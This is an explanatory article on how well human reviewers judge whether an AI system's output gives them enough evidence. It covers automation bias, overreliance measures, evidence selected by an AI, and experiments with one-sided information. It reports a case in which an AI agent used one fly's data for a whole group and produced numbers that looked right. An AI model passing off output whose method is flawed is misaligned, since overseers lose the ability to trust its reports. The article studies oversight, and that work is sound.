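# How well human overseers judge whether AI systems have shown them enough evidence

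## What it means to have seen enough evidence

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person checks what an AI system produces before anyone acts on it, or watches the system work and can step in. Doctors do this when they read an AI-drafted reply to a patient, and programmers do it when they approve code that an AI wrote. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues of a 2025 seminar at the German computer science centre Schloss Dagstuhl, defines oversight as monitoring AI-supported tasks and intervening in them to reduce risk, which in practice means catching errors, malfunctions and inadequate outputs. An overseer, or reviewer, is the person who checks an AI system's output and can accept, change or reject it.

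Reviewers need the power to intervene and the will to use it, but they also need to be in a position to know the relevant facts, which Langer and colleagues call epistemic access. This access is usually partial. A reviewer sees a summary of a long record, or a recommendation with a few reasons. They have to decide whether the output is acceptable and whether they have seen enough to tell, but an approval button records only the first decision.

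### A right number from a wrong analysis

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes an AI agent's result that was "numerically right but methodologically wrong". A computational biology laboratory gave AI agents (systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with software tools) a job much like its ordinary work. The agents had to compare how fast filmed fruit flies moved when a small LED light was on and when it was off. The laboratory normally averages the data for each fly and then averages across the group. One agent produced a tidy file whose numbers fell within the laboratory's tolerance, and the scientists at first thought the run had succeeded. When the team went back over the agent's steps, it found that the agent had used a single fly to stand in for the whole group, in effect duplicating that fly's data. The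 numbers fell within tolerance because this fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed.

A reviewer of that file faces three separate questions. Was the AI right? Does the evidence shown establish that it was right? And does the reviewer know whether the evidence establishes it? In the fly case, the averages were right, within tolerance. But the output file could not establish that the agent had analysed the whole group, because one typical fly can yield the same numbers as a full group. The scientists did not realise this until they looked at how the agent had produced the file.

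Whether the analysis is right depends on what the reviewer is approving. The averages are correct, which is enough for a reviewer who needs only those numbers. But if the reviewer plans to run the same analysis on the next batch of flies, the procedure will work only when the chosen fly happens to be typical.

Actual sufficiency is whether the available information supports the decision, judged against the full evidence or a known right answer. Perceived adequacy is the extent to which a person feels that this information is enough to decide on. The laboratory began with high perceived adequacy and low actual sufficiency, the mismatch that lets errors through. In the opposite mismatch, a reviewer who has enough information wastes time by asking for more.

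Whether evidence counts as sufficient depends on the standard used. The fly file passes when checked against the known correct numbers but fails when checked against the full record of the run. A researcher who scores reviewers only on whether they approved correct answers will therefore count a lucky approval as a good one.

Schrills and Franke (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction*. They use "input adequacy" to mean that the person and the machine together hold enough sufficiently correct information for the task. It has an objective side (what is present, and what the task needs) and an experiential side (what the person judges to be missing or unreliable). In their model, people compare the adequacy they perceive with the level they prefer, and look for more information when they sense a gap. In one of their examples,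 a recruiter's software has failed to pick up an applicant's contract jobs. The profile is incomplete, but a recruiter who sees a neat list of posts may sense no gap and so not look for more. Schrills and Franke offer the model as a conceptual framework that still needs its own tests, so it cannot establish how often people misjudge adequacy. It does explain why a misjudgment would matter, since people stop searching once they feel they have enough information.

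### Evidence that could have come out otherwise

The biologists lacked diagnostic evidence, meaning evidence that would look different if the AI's output were wrong. A table with a separate average for each fly would have provided it. If the agent had copied one fly's data across the group, the averages would all have been identical, and anyone could have spotted that.

Evidence that reveals one kind of fault can be useless for detecting another. Passi and Singh describe a second task from the same laboratory, in which the agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance" (foot on the ground) or "swing" (leg in the air). The lead researcher, whom they call Ryo, starts with a simple plot of the left and right front leg tips. A walking fly alternates its legs, so one line should rise as the other falls. If it doesn't, an earlier step has gone wrong. The plot reveals that sort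 of fault in a second or two.

Looking at the plot does not catch a shift of one video frame. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that passes data between them without a correction can attach every label to the wrong frame. The code still runs without an error, the two lines still alternate, and the plot still looks plausible. A reviewer who has seen the plot has enough evidence to rule out one mistake, but no evidence about the frame shift. To judge whether the evidence is enough, a reviewer needs some idea of how the output could be wrong, and the output itself may not provide that.

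### The same page, selected differently

How an AI system selects the evidence it presents matters as much as the evidence itself. Suppose a system recommends a proposal and lists three favourable findings. Half of all such proposals are sound, so the odds that this one is sound are 1 to 1 before anyone reads the findings. Suppose also that each finding is favourable 60% of the time when a proposal is sound and 30% of the time when it is not, independently of the other findings. Each favourable finding is then twice as likely when the proposal is sound as when it is not.

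Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, has a simple form for odds: multiply the prior odds by the ratio of how likely the evidence is in the one case to how likely it is in the other. If the three findings are a random draw from the file, each one doubles the odds:

1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8

The odds are now 8 to 1, a probability of 8/9, or about 89%, that the proposal is sound.

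Now suppose that the AI searched a long file and listed three findings because they were favourable. If every file contains at least three such findings, whether the proposal is good or bad, the AI would have produced a page like this one either way. The ratio is therefore 1, and the probability that the proposal is good stays at 50%. The reviewer would see the same page if the findings had been drawn at random. A reviewer who assumes they were will be 89% sure that the proposal is good but right only half the time.

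Real files lie between these extremes, where the answer depends on how much material the AI had to choose from. The table is based on the same 60% and 30%, and on the assumption that the AI lists three favourable findings whenever the file contains three.

| Findings in the file | Chance of at least three favourable findings if the proposal is sound | The same chance if it is unsound | Probability that the proposal is sound, given the page |
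|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 22% | 3% | 89% |
| 5 | 68% | 16% | 81% |
| 10 | 99% | 62% | 62% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 96% | 51% |

When there are 20 findings to pick from, the page gives almost no evidence of whether the proposal is sound, even though each finding on it is true and relevant. Adding more favourable findings chosen in the same way would help little. Reporting how many of the 20 were favourable would help much more, because in this example a sound proposal yields about 12 favourable findings and an unsound one about 6.

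This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Anyone who asks a system for the reasons behind its recommendation is asking it to select some information and leave out the rest. The reviewer may see no sign of what was left out. Researchers have deliberately created a similar situation by giving people the arguments for only one side of a proposed school merger.

### Two meanings of "omission"

An information omission is relevant information, such as a finding, that the AI's output leaves out. Research on automation instead uses "omission" to mean a mistake that the reviewer makes.

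That usage comes from aviation. In the 1990s, psychologists studied pilots whose cockpit computers had begun to calculate, monitor and diagnose for them. They used the term "automation bias" for the tendency to let an automated system's output replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes automated cues used this way as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" and traces two kinds of error to this tendency. A reviewer makes a commission error by following the system's wrong advice, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false warning. A reviewer makes an omission error by missing a problem that the system did not flag, as when a pilot overlooks a drift in altitude because no alert sounded. The concern extended early on to process control and medicine. *Does automation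 bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which reports one of the first experiments, on a simulated flight task, lists nuclear power plants and intensive care units alongside cockpits as places where such aids were spreading.

An information omission is thus a property of the output, while an omission error occurs during review, and either can happen without the other. If a summary leaves out a fact but the reviewer finds it in the source, there is an information omission and no omission error. If a control panel displays every reading but the alarm stays silent and the operator misses the one reading that is out of range, there is an omission error and no information omission. The two often coincide, and then it matters whether the reviewer could have found the missing fact. A recruiter who could open the original résumé with one click had a chance to notice the missing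 jobs. A recruiter who had only the parsed profile had much less chance, and it seems odd to call the result that recruiter's bias.

In a review of people's errors with alerting systems, Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that terms such as "over-reliance" can reflect a misunderstanding of the causes, since several mechanisms can lead a person to miss what the machine did not flag. The favoured responses, training and changes in procedure, do not address all of these mechanisms. The caution about terms is fair. A missed problem shows that the check failed, but it takes further evidence to show that complacency was the reason.

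### Why institutions depend on this judgment

Organisations that use AI for consequential decisions generally cannot redo all of the system's work, so they appoint someone to review it. This safeguard is only as good as the reviewer's sense of when to look further. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the consolidated text of July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that high-risk AI systems be supplied in a form that enables their overseers to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias. The article sets no standard for how much evidence an overseer should have seen before accepting an output. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the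 Digital Omnibus on AI, the article will apply only from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Awareness of automation bias is useful because it may prompt a reviewer to ask for the rest of the file, but awareness alone does not enable the reviewer to tell a random page from a selected one. A perfectly vigilant reviewer who sees only the three favourable findings, and has not been told how the system chose them, can no more tell whether they are representative than a careless one can.

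Agents make the problem harder because there is more to see. Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight of an agent consists of adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three. In the systems they observed, builders put most of their effort into intervention and sometimes control. They neglected knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. Passi and Singh did their fieldwork with a team that tests agents on benchmark tasks and examines the runs afterwards. It shows in detail how a clean output can conceal a bad procedure, but not how often this happens or how often reviewers in other workplaces would notice.

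Having enough evidence also doesn't require seeing everything. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer the question, and a user auditing the answer would have had to read a 7,230-word log. Such a log may well contain the evidence needed to diagnose a failure and still leave the reviewer unable to find it in the time available. Passi and Singh therefore ask builders for "actionable, not exhaustive" transparency, in which the interface shows the few cues that reveal a failure while the user can still act. This seems right, but it lets the builder select the evidence, and a reviewer who sees only the chosen cues has to trust that they would have looked different if the agent had gone wrong.

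## How studies measure overreliance, confidence and missed omissions

To find out whether reviewers are right to trust what they see, a researcher needs information the reviewers lack about which outputs are wrong or what they leave out. Researchers use four main designs: they plant errors in the outputs, compare reviewers with people who handle the same cases without the AI, give some people part of the evidence and others all of it, or log what reviewers open, watch and test. Studies often combine two of these, because a count of missed errors is hard to interpret without knowing how often people would have missed them anyway.

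### Planted errors and a comparison without the AI

A seeded error is an error that researchers put into an AI output to see whether reviewers find it. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, planted faults in a simulated prescribing system and tested 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degrees. Each student prescribed medicines for nine fictional patients. Every patient's list included one medicine that was plainly unsafe for that patient, and a clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine errors potentially lethal and five serious. In a third of the scenarios, the software raised an alert about the unsafe medicine. In another third, it gave no alert about that medicine but raised a false alert about a safe one. The remaining scenarios had no alerts, and the students knew this. They could open a standard drug reference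 throughout and were told to check the alerts against it.

Students missed the unsafe medicine in 8.3% of scenarios when the alerts were correct, 49.1% when they worked without any alerts, and 77.8% when the software failed to flag it. The faulty software therefore accounts for an increase of 28.7 percentage points over unaided students, and the difficulty of the task accounts for the rest. Students made the commission error of withholding the safe medicine in 64.3% of scenarios with a false alert but only 7.4% of those without alerts, so nearly all of these errors came from following the software. The unaided comparison matters most for omission errors, because people also overlook things when they work without software.

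This comparison works only if both sets of reviewers face the same cases. Lyell and colleagues randomly allocated the nine scenarios to conditions for each student, so that a hard scenario would not always be paired with the faulty software. Even with a control group, seeding faults measures only how often people catch the faults that researchers thought of, not how often the system makes those faults in use.

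### One reviewer and a hundred outputs

An invented example shows how the common measures relate. A reviewer checks 100 outputs from an AI, 80 of which are right. The reviewer accepts 76 of the right outputs and replaces the other 4 with wrong answers. The reviewer also accepts 14 of the 20 wrong outputs and corrects the other 6. After every decision, the reviewer reports being 85% confident.

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
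|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | outputs accepted ÷ all outputs | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% |
| Overreliance | wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs | 14 ÷ 20 = 70% |
| Underreliance | right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs | 4 ÷ 80 = 5% |
| Accuracy | right final decisions ÷ all decisions | (76 + 6) ÷ 100 = 82% |
| Calibration gap | mean confidence − accuracy | 85 − 82 = 3 points |
| Discrimination | mean confidence when right − mean confidence when wrong | 85 − 85 = 0 points |

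Anyone who saw only the agreement rate, the accuracy and the calibration gap would think well of this reviewer. But the reviewer is there to catch the 20 wrong outputs, and on those is right 30% of the time while feeling 85% confident, a gap of 55 points. On the 80 right outputs the reviewer is right 95% of the time and so is underconfident by 10 points. The overall gap is small because the two errors nearly cancel:

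0.8 × (−10) + 0.2 × 55 = 3

Discrimination is zero, so a supervisor could not use the confidence ratings to choose which decisions to recheck. Another reviewer might make the same 100 decisions but report 90% confidence on the 82 right ones and 60% on the 18 wrong ones. Mean confidence would still be about 85% and the calibration gap about 3 points, but discrimination would be 30 points. A supervisor who rechecked the low-confidence decisions would find all 18 mistakes.

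An overreliance rate of 70% doesn't measure how much harm the AI's advice did. If unaided reviewers get 12 of the same 20 cases right (60%) and the assisted reviewer gets 6, the advice lowered accuracy on those cases by 30 percentage points. Eight of the assisted reviewer's 14 failures would have been likely anyway. The AI may still help overall, since unaided reviewers would need to get 70 of the other 80 cases right to match the assisted reviewer's total of 82.

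To measure missed omissions, researchers remove a known fact from some outputs and calculate the share of those outputs that reviewers approve without restoring the fact or asking for it. This rate of missed omissions works like the overreliance rate.

A researcher can also compare each person's final answers with the ones they first gave unaided. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) had 249 people answer multiple-choice logic questions, see an AI's answer, and then keep or change their own. The AI's advice was wrong on two of every six questions. The main measure in this design is the switch fraction, which is how often people moved to the AI's answer when they had first disagreed with it. The researchers also counted how often people kept a right answer when the AI was wrong, and how often they took the AI's advice when it was right and they had been wrong. If the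 invented reviewer had first got 12 of the 20 hard cases right and then kept only 6 of those answers, the first of these figures would be 50%.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reports evidence that people rely on an AI more when they see its recommendation before forming their own view. A two-stage experiment, which asks people for their own answer before showing them the AI's, may therefore make them more careful than they would be in a job where they read the AI's draft first.

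Gaole He and colleagues measured confidence by asking people, after each batch of six questions, how many they thought they had got right. Subtracting the true number from this estimate gives a calibration gap for the batch. It doesn't measure discrimination, which is whether people are more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, because that requires a confidence rating for each answer. People who overestimated their scores relied less on the AI, so overconfidence and overreliance shouldn't be treated as the same fault.

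### How much evidence people demand

Reviewers can reduce overreliance by rejecting more of everything, but this increases underreliance. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, separates how well people can tell two things apart from how much evidence they require before they speak up. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task, in which overseers search for cues of risk or faulty behaviour.

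The two quantities are sensitivity, *d′*, and the criterion, *c*. With *H* for the hit rate, *F* for the false alarm rate, and *Z* for the function that converts a proportion into standard units of the normal curve:

*d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

In the invented example, a "signal" is a wrong output. The reviewer objects to 6 of the 20 wrong outputs (*H* = 0.30) and to 4 of the 80 right ones (*F* = 0.05), which gives a *d′* of about 1.12 and a *c* of about 1.08. The positive criterion means the reviewer needs a lot of evidence before objecting. With the same sensitivity and a criterion of zero, the reviewer would catch about 14 of the wrong outputs instead of 6, but would also reject about 23 of the right ones instead of 4. Accuracy would fall from 82% to about 71%. Whether the zero criterion is better depends on how much worse it is to let an error through than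 to reject a good output.

Accuracy can also stay level while the criterion moves. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people in the UK to judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some had no AI help, some received recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and others had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. In all three groups that received a recommendation, with or without extra explanation, the criterion was 0.19 to 0.34 lower than in the unaided group, meaning that people declared a theme present on less evidence. A researcher who compared only accuracy would have missed this effect. The group with tools and no recommendation did not differ significantly from the unaided group. The task was a word puzzle with 20 trials per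 person, so the size of the shift may not carry over to other work.

### Agreement with an AI that is right half the time

Many researchers measure automation bias by counting how often people agree with the AI. As Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, point out, this count cannot distinguish a person who follows the AI from one who reached the same answer independently. The expected overlap is easy to calculate for a yes-or-no question. If the reviewer is right with probability *p* and the AI with probability *q*, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability

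*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)

A reviewer who is right 80% of the time will agree with an equally accurate AI on 68% of cases without ever looking at its answers.

Agreement also counts good and bad acceptances alike. In the invented example, 90% agreement could mean any overreliance rate from 50% to 100%, and any accuracy from 90% down to 70%.

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 Americans with no special expertise to grant or deny parole to people whose profiles came from real criminal records, with sex, ethnicity and other personal details reassigned. Each participant made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers measured automation bias as the percentage of decisions that matched the AI's, whether or not the AI was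 right. Agreement was 58.85% with the recommendation alone and 56.61% with the chart, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The recommendations were simulated, and right in exactly half the cases. With *q* at one half, the formula gives 50% agreement for a participant who ignored the AI, however good or bad their own judgment. So agreement of 59% suggests that the AI somewhat influenced participants, but it doesn't show whether they followed good advice or bad. Participants who took all the right advice and 18% of the wrong advice would also agree with the AI 59% of the time, and would be right in 91% of cases.

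Accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions of the experiment, which allows a rough estimate of overreliance. Let *a* be the share of right recommendations that participants followed and *b* the share of wrong ones they followed, which measures overreliance. Since half the recommendations were right, agreement is (*a* + *b*)/2 and accuracy is (*a* + 1 − *b*)/2. If both averages cover the same 16 decisions, *a* is about 68% and *b* about 49%. Participants working alone were wrong about 40% of the time, so wrong advice raised their error rate by nine or ten points, while right advice lowered it by about eight. The two effects cancelled out, so overall accuracy barely changed. With the bias chart, the same calculation gives overreliance of about 47%, little changed from 49%.

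The advice influenced people only slightly, and they had little reason to follow it, since it was no more accurate than a coin toss. Daish and colleagues suggest that the advice may have seemed random, and caution that people might respond differently to an AI that performs well.

### Did people sense the gap?

Suppose people who read an AI's summary of a case rate the information 5.5 out of 7 for adequacy. To interpret that rating, researchers need a second group, assigned at random, to read the full file and answer the same question. If the full-file readers also give a 5.5, the summary readers have not sensed that anything is missing. If the full-file readers give a 6.8, the summary readers have sensed part of the gap. If the full-file readers give only a 4, perhaps because the file contains conflicting reports, the omissions have made the evidence seem more adequate than it is.

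The full-information group also shows whether the missing material mattered. If 80% of summary readers approve a proposal but only 45% of full-file readers do, the summary was not sufficient for the decision, and any readers who rated it highly for adequacy were wrong. If both groups approve at the same rate, the summary may have been enough. For a finer answer, researchers can estimate the value of information, which is how much one more fact would reduce the expected error or the resulting harm. The school-merger experiment used this kind of control group.

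Comparing groups can show that people with half the evidence felt as well informed as people with all of it, but not which individuals would have asked for more given the chance. To find that out, researchers can make the missing material available and record who seeks it out. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracking clicks on sources and follow-up questions alongside people's final answers.

A click shows only that someone opened a page. In earlier research that Lyell and colleagues review, some people who followed wrong advice had skipped the information that would have exposed it, but others had looked at everything they needed and still followed the advice, an effect known as "looking but not seeing". *Keeping an Eye on AI* also distinguishes whether overseers can access cues from whether they can detect them. Logs are good evidence of access but weak evidence of detection. A missing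 click is ambiguous too, because an experienced reviewer may already know what the page contains. Research on programmers who approve a coding agent's work uses a three-part measure of oversight.

### When the output is a page of text

Most of these measures come from experiments in which the AI gives one answer and the person accepts or rejects it. When the answer is a number, researchers can use the weight of advice, which is how far the person moves towards the AI's figure divided by how far their first guess was from it. Someone who first guesses 40, sees the AI's estimate of 60 and settles on 55 has a weight of advice of 15/20, or 0.75.

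Long text doesn't fit this pattern. Ibrahim and colleagues note that a person may accept the general direction of a language model's answer but doubt one factual claim in it, or agree with an argument but reject the recommendation it supports. In a long exchange, the model may also influence how the person frames the question, leaving no independent first judgment to compare with the last. They suggest measuring how much of the text a person adopts. This is reasonable for errors in the text, but it can't detect missed omissions, because a reviewer may keep every sentence of an incomplete draft and all of them may be true.

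They also propose judging reliance by outcomes when a question has no agreed right answer. On this definition, people overrely when they use the model and do not get the result they wanted. This helps with questions such as career advice, but it counts bad luck as overreliance and misses approvals that turned out well by luck, such as the biologists' first acceptance of the fly file.

### Crowd workers and experts

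Researchers disagree about how far results from online participants apply to people reviewing AI output in their own jobs. Ziadeh and Knoche found that only 12 of the 41 papers in their survey tested a system with the domain experts it was meant for. They compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Of the nine, five used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, who had no stake in the subject and good reason to finish quickly. Two used people with domain training on tasks unlike their normal work, such as labelling medical articles by topic. Those that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias. These subgroups add up to ten rather than nine, so the counts are approximate. All four studies that found no bias had experts doing work that suited their jobs. Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that much of the reported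 automation bias could come from participants with no incentive to check.

This is plausible, but the comparison cannot establish it because the studies differ in more than who took part. Most of those that found bias asked for predictions, a harder kind of task that Ziadeh and Knoche link to greater reliance on AI. Ziadeh and Knoche also sort studies by whether each found bias, and a small study of experts can easily miss a real effect. Faulty alerts had a large effect on the medical students in the prescribing experiment, who were not crowd workers and were doing work they would soon do as junior doctors.

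Benk and Miller go further and argue that expertise doesn't protect people from the shift in how much evidence they demand. In their experiment, people who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their knowledge had no significant effect on the criterion, the measure of how much evidence they demanded. All the participants were lay people, however, so "expertise" here means skill at word puzzles. The result still raises the possibility, which the survey leaves open, that experts catch more errors because they know more but demand less evidence when an AI makes a recommendation. Crowd-worker studies probably overstate how often a motivated professional would approve an obvious error, but they may be a better guide to errors that the professional would also find hard to see.

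### Errors that come too often

Experimenters include many wrong outputs because they need errors to study. The advice was wrong a third of the time in the logic experiment and half the time in the parole experiment. In the prescribing experiment, every patient's list included an unsafe medicine. A system in real use may fail far less often, and people search differently when they rarely find anything.

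The best evidence comes from breast cancer screening. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, into the normal workload of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same 7 of the 15 cancers missed in normal work, and at least one found each of the other 8. False alarms were somewhat less common in normal work (20% against 27%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

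The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer, since the laboratory readers knew they were in a study and that no patient's care depended on them. They missed fewer cancers, even though this knowledge might have made them less careful. Laboratory work that varied only the frequency also found that people missed more targets when targets were rarer. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets that appeared half the time, 16% of those that appeared 10% of the time and 30% of those that appeared 1% of the time. The effect is hard to remove, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

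Adding reviewers may not prevent missed omissions. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people who labelled images missed more targets when targets were rare, and pooling several people's judgments did not remove the problem. When the typical person is wrong about a case, a larger group is more likely to be wrong than a smaller one.

These are visual searches, and it is not known whether the effect is as large for someone reading AI-written text or code. If it is similar, experiments with many seeded errors make reviewers look more vigilant than they would be at work. Frequent errors may also have an opposing effect, because a reviewer who keeps catching the AI's mistakes may come to distrust it and reject good outputs too. Rejections of good outputs matter much more when errors are rare. The invented reviewer, who rejects 5% of right outputs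 and accepts 70% of wrong ones, improves slightly on an AI that is right 80% of the time. If the AI were right 99% of the time, the same reviewer would be about 94% accurate, which is worse than approving everything.

Testing at realistic error rates is slow. If 1% of outputs are wrong, a researcher needs about 2,000 outputs to observe 20 errors. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely insert cases with known answers into ordinary work to audit how many cancers their readers miss. In their own study, this meant inventing names and records for 100 patients and keeping every test case from getting an official report.

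## People given one side of a case or an AI summary

The school-merger experiment tests whether people notice when they have seen only part of a case. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) compare people who don't notice to a driver who honks at the car in front for waiting too long at a stop sign, and then sees a mother pushing a stroller across the road. Both drivers agree that nobody should run over pedestrians, but the driver who honked didn't know about the mother and had no sign that any information was missing.

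### Seven pieces of information or four

The researchers recruited 1,501 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and kept the 1,261 who passed an attention check. Everyone read an article about a school whose water supply was drying up. The school could stay where it was and hope for rain, or merge with another school, which had risks of its own. The 252 people in the control group read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral item. Another 503 read only the arguments for merging and the neutral item, and 506 read only the arguments for staying separate and the neutral item. People in these two groups had no way of knowing that the article left anything out.

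Everyone then recommended a course of action. Afterward, half of each one-sided group rated the information they had read. The other half read a second article with the missing arguments and then recommended a course of action again. Gehlbach and colleagues split the groups because people who rate their information and are then shown the other side's arguments may suspect a trick.

People rated four pieces of information as adequate as seven. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference was 0.00, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.021 to 0.022. An equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore, supported the same conclusion. People also felt about equally able to make a competent decision, with averages of 0.81 in the control group, 0.81 among those who read the case for merging and 0.80 among those who read the case for staying separate.

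About 88% of people who had read only the case for merging recommended it, compared with 55% of the control group and about 23% of those who had read only the case against. People in every group also thought most others would agree with them, guessing on average that 62% to 68% would make the same recommendation. Opinion was much closer to an even split among people who had read everything.

The one-sided readers were also more confident that they had picked the smartest action, averaging .71 against .65 in the control group. Among those who then read the second article, average confidence fell from .71 to .67. Gehlbach and colleagues had not specified the confidence analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the adequacy result, but both comparisons link reading only one side to higher confidence.

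After reading both sides, people recommended a merger about as often as the control group did, whichever side they had read first. The researchers had expected them to still favour the first side more than the control group did. Most people kept their first answer (64% of those who began with the case for merging and 68% of those who began with the case against), but those who switched could have been enough to bring the two groups close together. If they all moved away from the side they had read first, support for merging would have fallen from 88% to 52% among those who began with the case for it and risen from 23% to 55% among those who began with the case against.

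The missing arguments changed the recommendation of about one reader in three, which is good evidence that the first article was not sufficient for the decision. It is also mildly encouraging that people used the missing information once they had it. Gehlbach and colleagues had based their prediction on a well-known 1979 experiment about capital punishment. They suspect their result differed because many people already have firm views on the death penalty, while nobody had a prior opinion about the fictional school.

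### Whether "illusion" is the right word

The adequacy scale averages five ratings: whether the information was sufficient in quantity, relevant, believable, important and trustworthy. Four pieces of information can be just as relevant and trustworthy as seven, so people who gave the same ratings on those points made no mistake. Only the quantity rating directly concerns missing information, and averaging can hide a change in it. If the quantity rating had fallen by .08 and the other four had each risen by .02, the average would not have changed. Gehlbach and colleagues acknowledge that they defined adequacy broadly and suggest that later studies might ask about quantity alone.

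Responses to a separate question partly address this worry. The researchers asked people to rate whether they understood enough of the key details to make a good decision. The average rating was around two-thirds of the way up the scale in every group, whether people had read half the arguments or all of them.

Two-thirds is short of complete, however, and participants may have sensed a gap. Their answers on whether they still had questions about the school averaged close to the midpoint, and their curiosity about a second article averaged .70. But people who rated their information as more adequate were slightly more curious, so wanting to read on may have had little to do with feeling uninformed.

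Whether the one-sided readers reasoned badly is also debatable. As with the page of selected favourable findings described earlier, their confidence was reasonable if the article was a fair account, and their mistake was to assume that it was. Gehlbach and colleagues anticipate the objection that their result is obvious because participants could not have known what they were missing, and reply that people outside the laboratory often can't know either. That seems right, but it means the experiment tests what people assume when nothing prompts them to doubt, and "illusion" suggests a mistake that is harder to correct.

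The setting limits what the result implies for people who review AI output. The participants' recommendations had no consequences, the topic was new to them, and no AI was involved. A specialist who knows what a complete file looks like may notice a missing section that a lay reader would overlook. Gehlbach and colleagues ran the experiment twice with similar results, but there seems to have been no independent replication. A related finding has more support. FORRT's *People use less information than they think to make up their minds*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records one successful replication, in 2024, of Klein and O'Brien's 2018 study of the same name.

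### People who knew that they had heard one side

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested whether it helps to tell people that half the case is missing. They did so almost thirty years before Gehlbach and colleagues, who do not cite their work. In the first of their four experiments, 137 students at San Jose State University considered six short legal disputes. Some, called jurors, read both sides' arguments and voted individually. The rest estimated how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. For some cases they read a background summary and one side's arguments, and for others only the background. The researchers repeatedly told them in the instructions that the jurors had seen both sides.

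In one of the cases, a union representative named David Thornton sues a drugstore for false arrest. A manager had told him to stop talking to employees on the shop floor and to meet them in a back room during their breaks, which the union contract allowed the store to require. Thornton refused, and the manager had him arrested for trespassing. Thornton's side argued that the store had dropped a long-standing practice in order to intimidate him, while the store's side argued that it had merely enforced the contract. The background summary already mentioned the contract, so a student who read only Thornton's arguments could have guessed the store's reply. Brenner and colleagues wrote all six cases so that neither side's arguments added new facts.

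Students still leaned towards the side they had read. On average, they estimated 12.3 votes for the plaintiff after reading the plaintiff's arguments and 9.5 after reading the defendant's, while the jurors, who had read both, estimated 11.3. Each person also gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number. The ranges averaged 10.4 votes wide with one side's arguments and 11.1 with both, so people with less information were slightly more confident. However, students who had read the plaintiff's side made larger errors than the jurors, and those who had read the defendant's side were about as accurate as the jurors.

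The bias was larger when the arguments were longer and more vivid. In a later experiment, 203 students watched actors play the lawyers in two of the cases, with nearly four minutes of argument for each side. The gap between the two one-sided groups was almost five votes, compared with just under three in the first experiment.

Not knowing that arguments were missing can't explain these results, though it might explain those of the school experiment. Brenner and colleagues argue that confidence depends mainly on how consistent the available information is. Arguments from one side all support the same conclusion, while adding the other side's arguments introduces conflict, so a person can learn more and feel less sure. The same mechanism could explain why the school readers were more confident with half the arguments than with all of them. If so, a label such as "this summary may be incomplete"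 may not help a reviewer much, because it doesn't make the summary any less consistent.

A more specific prompt worked much better. In the last experiment, Brenner and colleagues gave 149 Stanford students one side of each of two cases. Before estimating the votes, half the students rated how strong the other side's arguments were likely to be compared with the ones they had read. Answering this question cut the gap between the estimates of those who had read the plaintiff's side and those who had read the defendant's from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, these students expected the unseen arguments to be only slightly weaker. The researchers conclude that people are biased mostly because they fail to consider the other side, and less because they think poorly of it.

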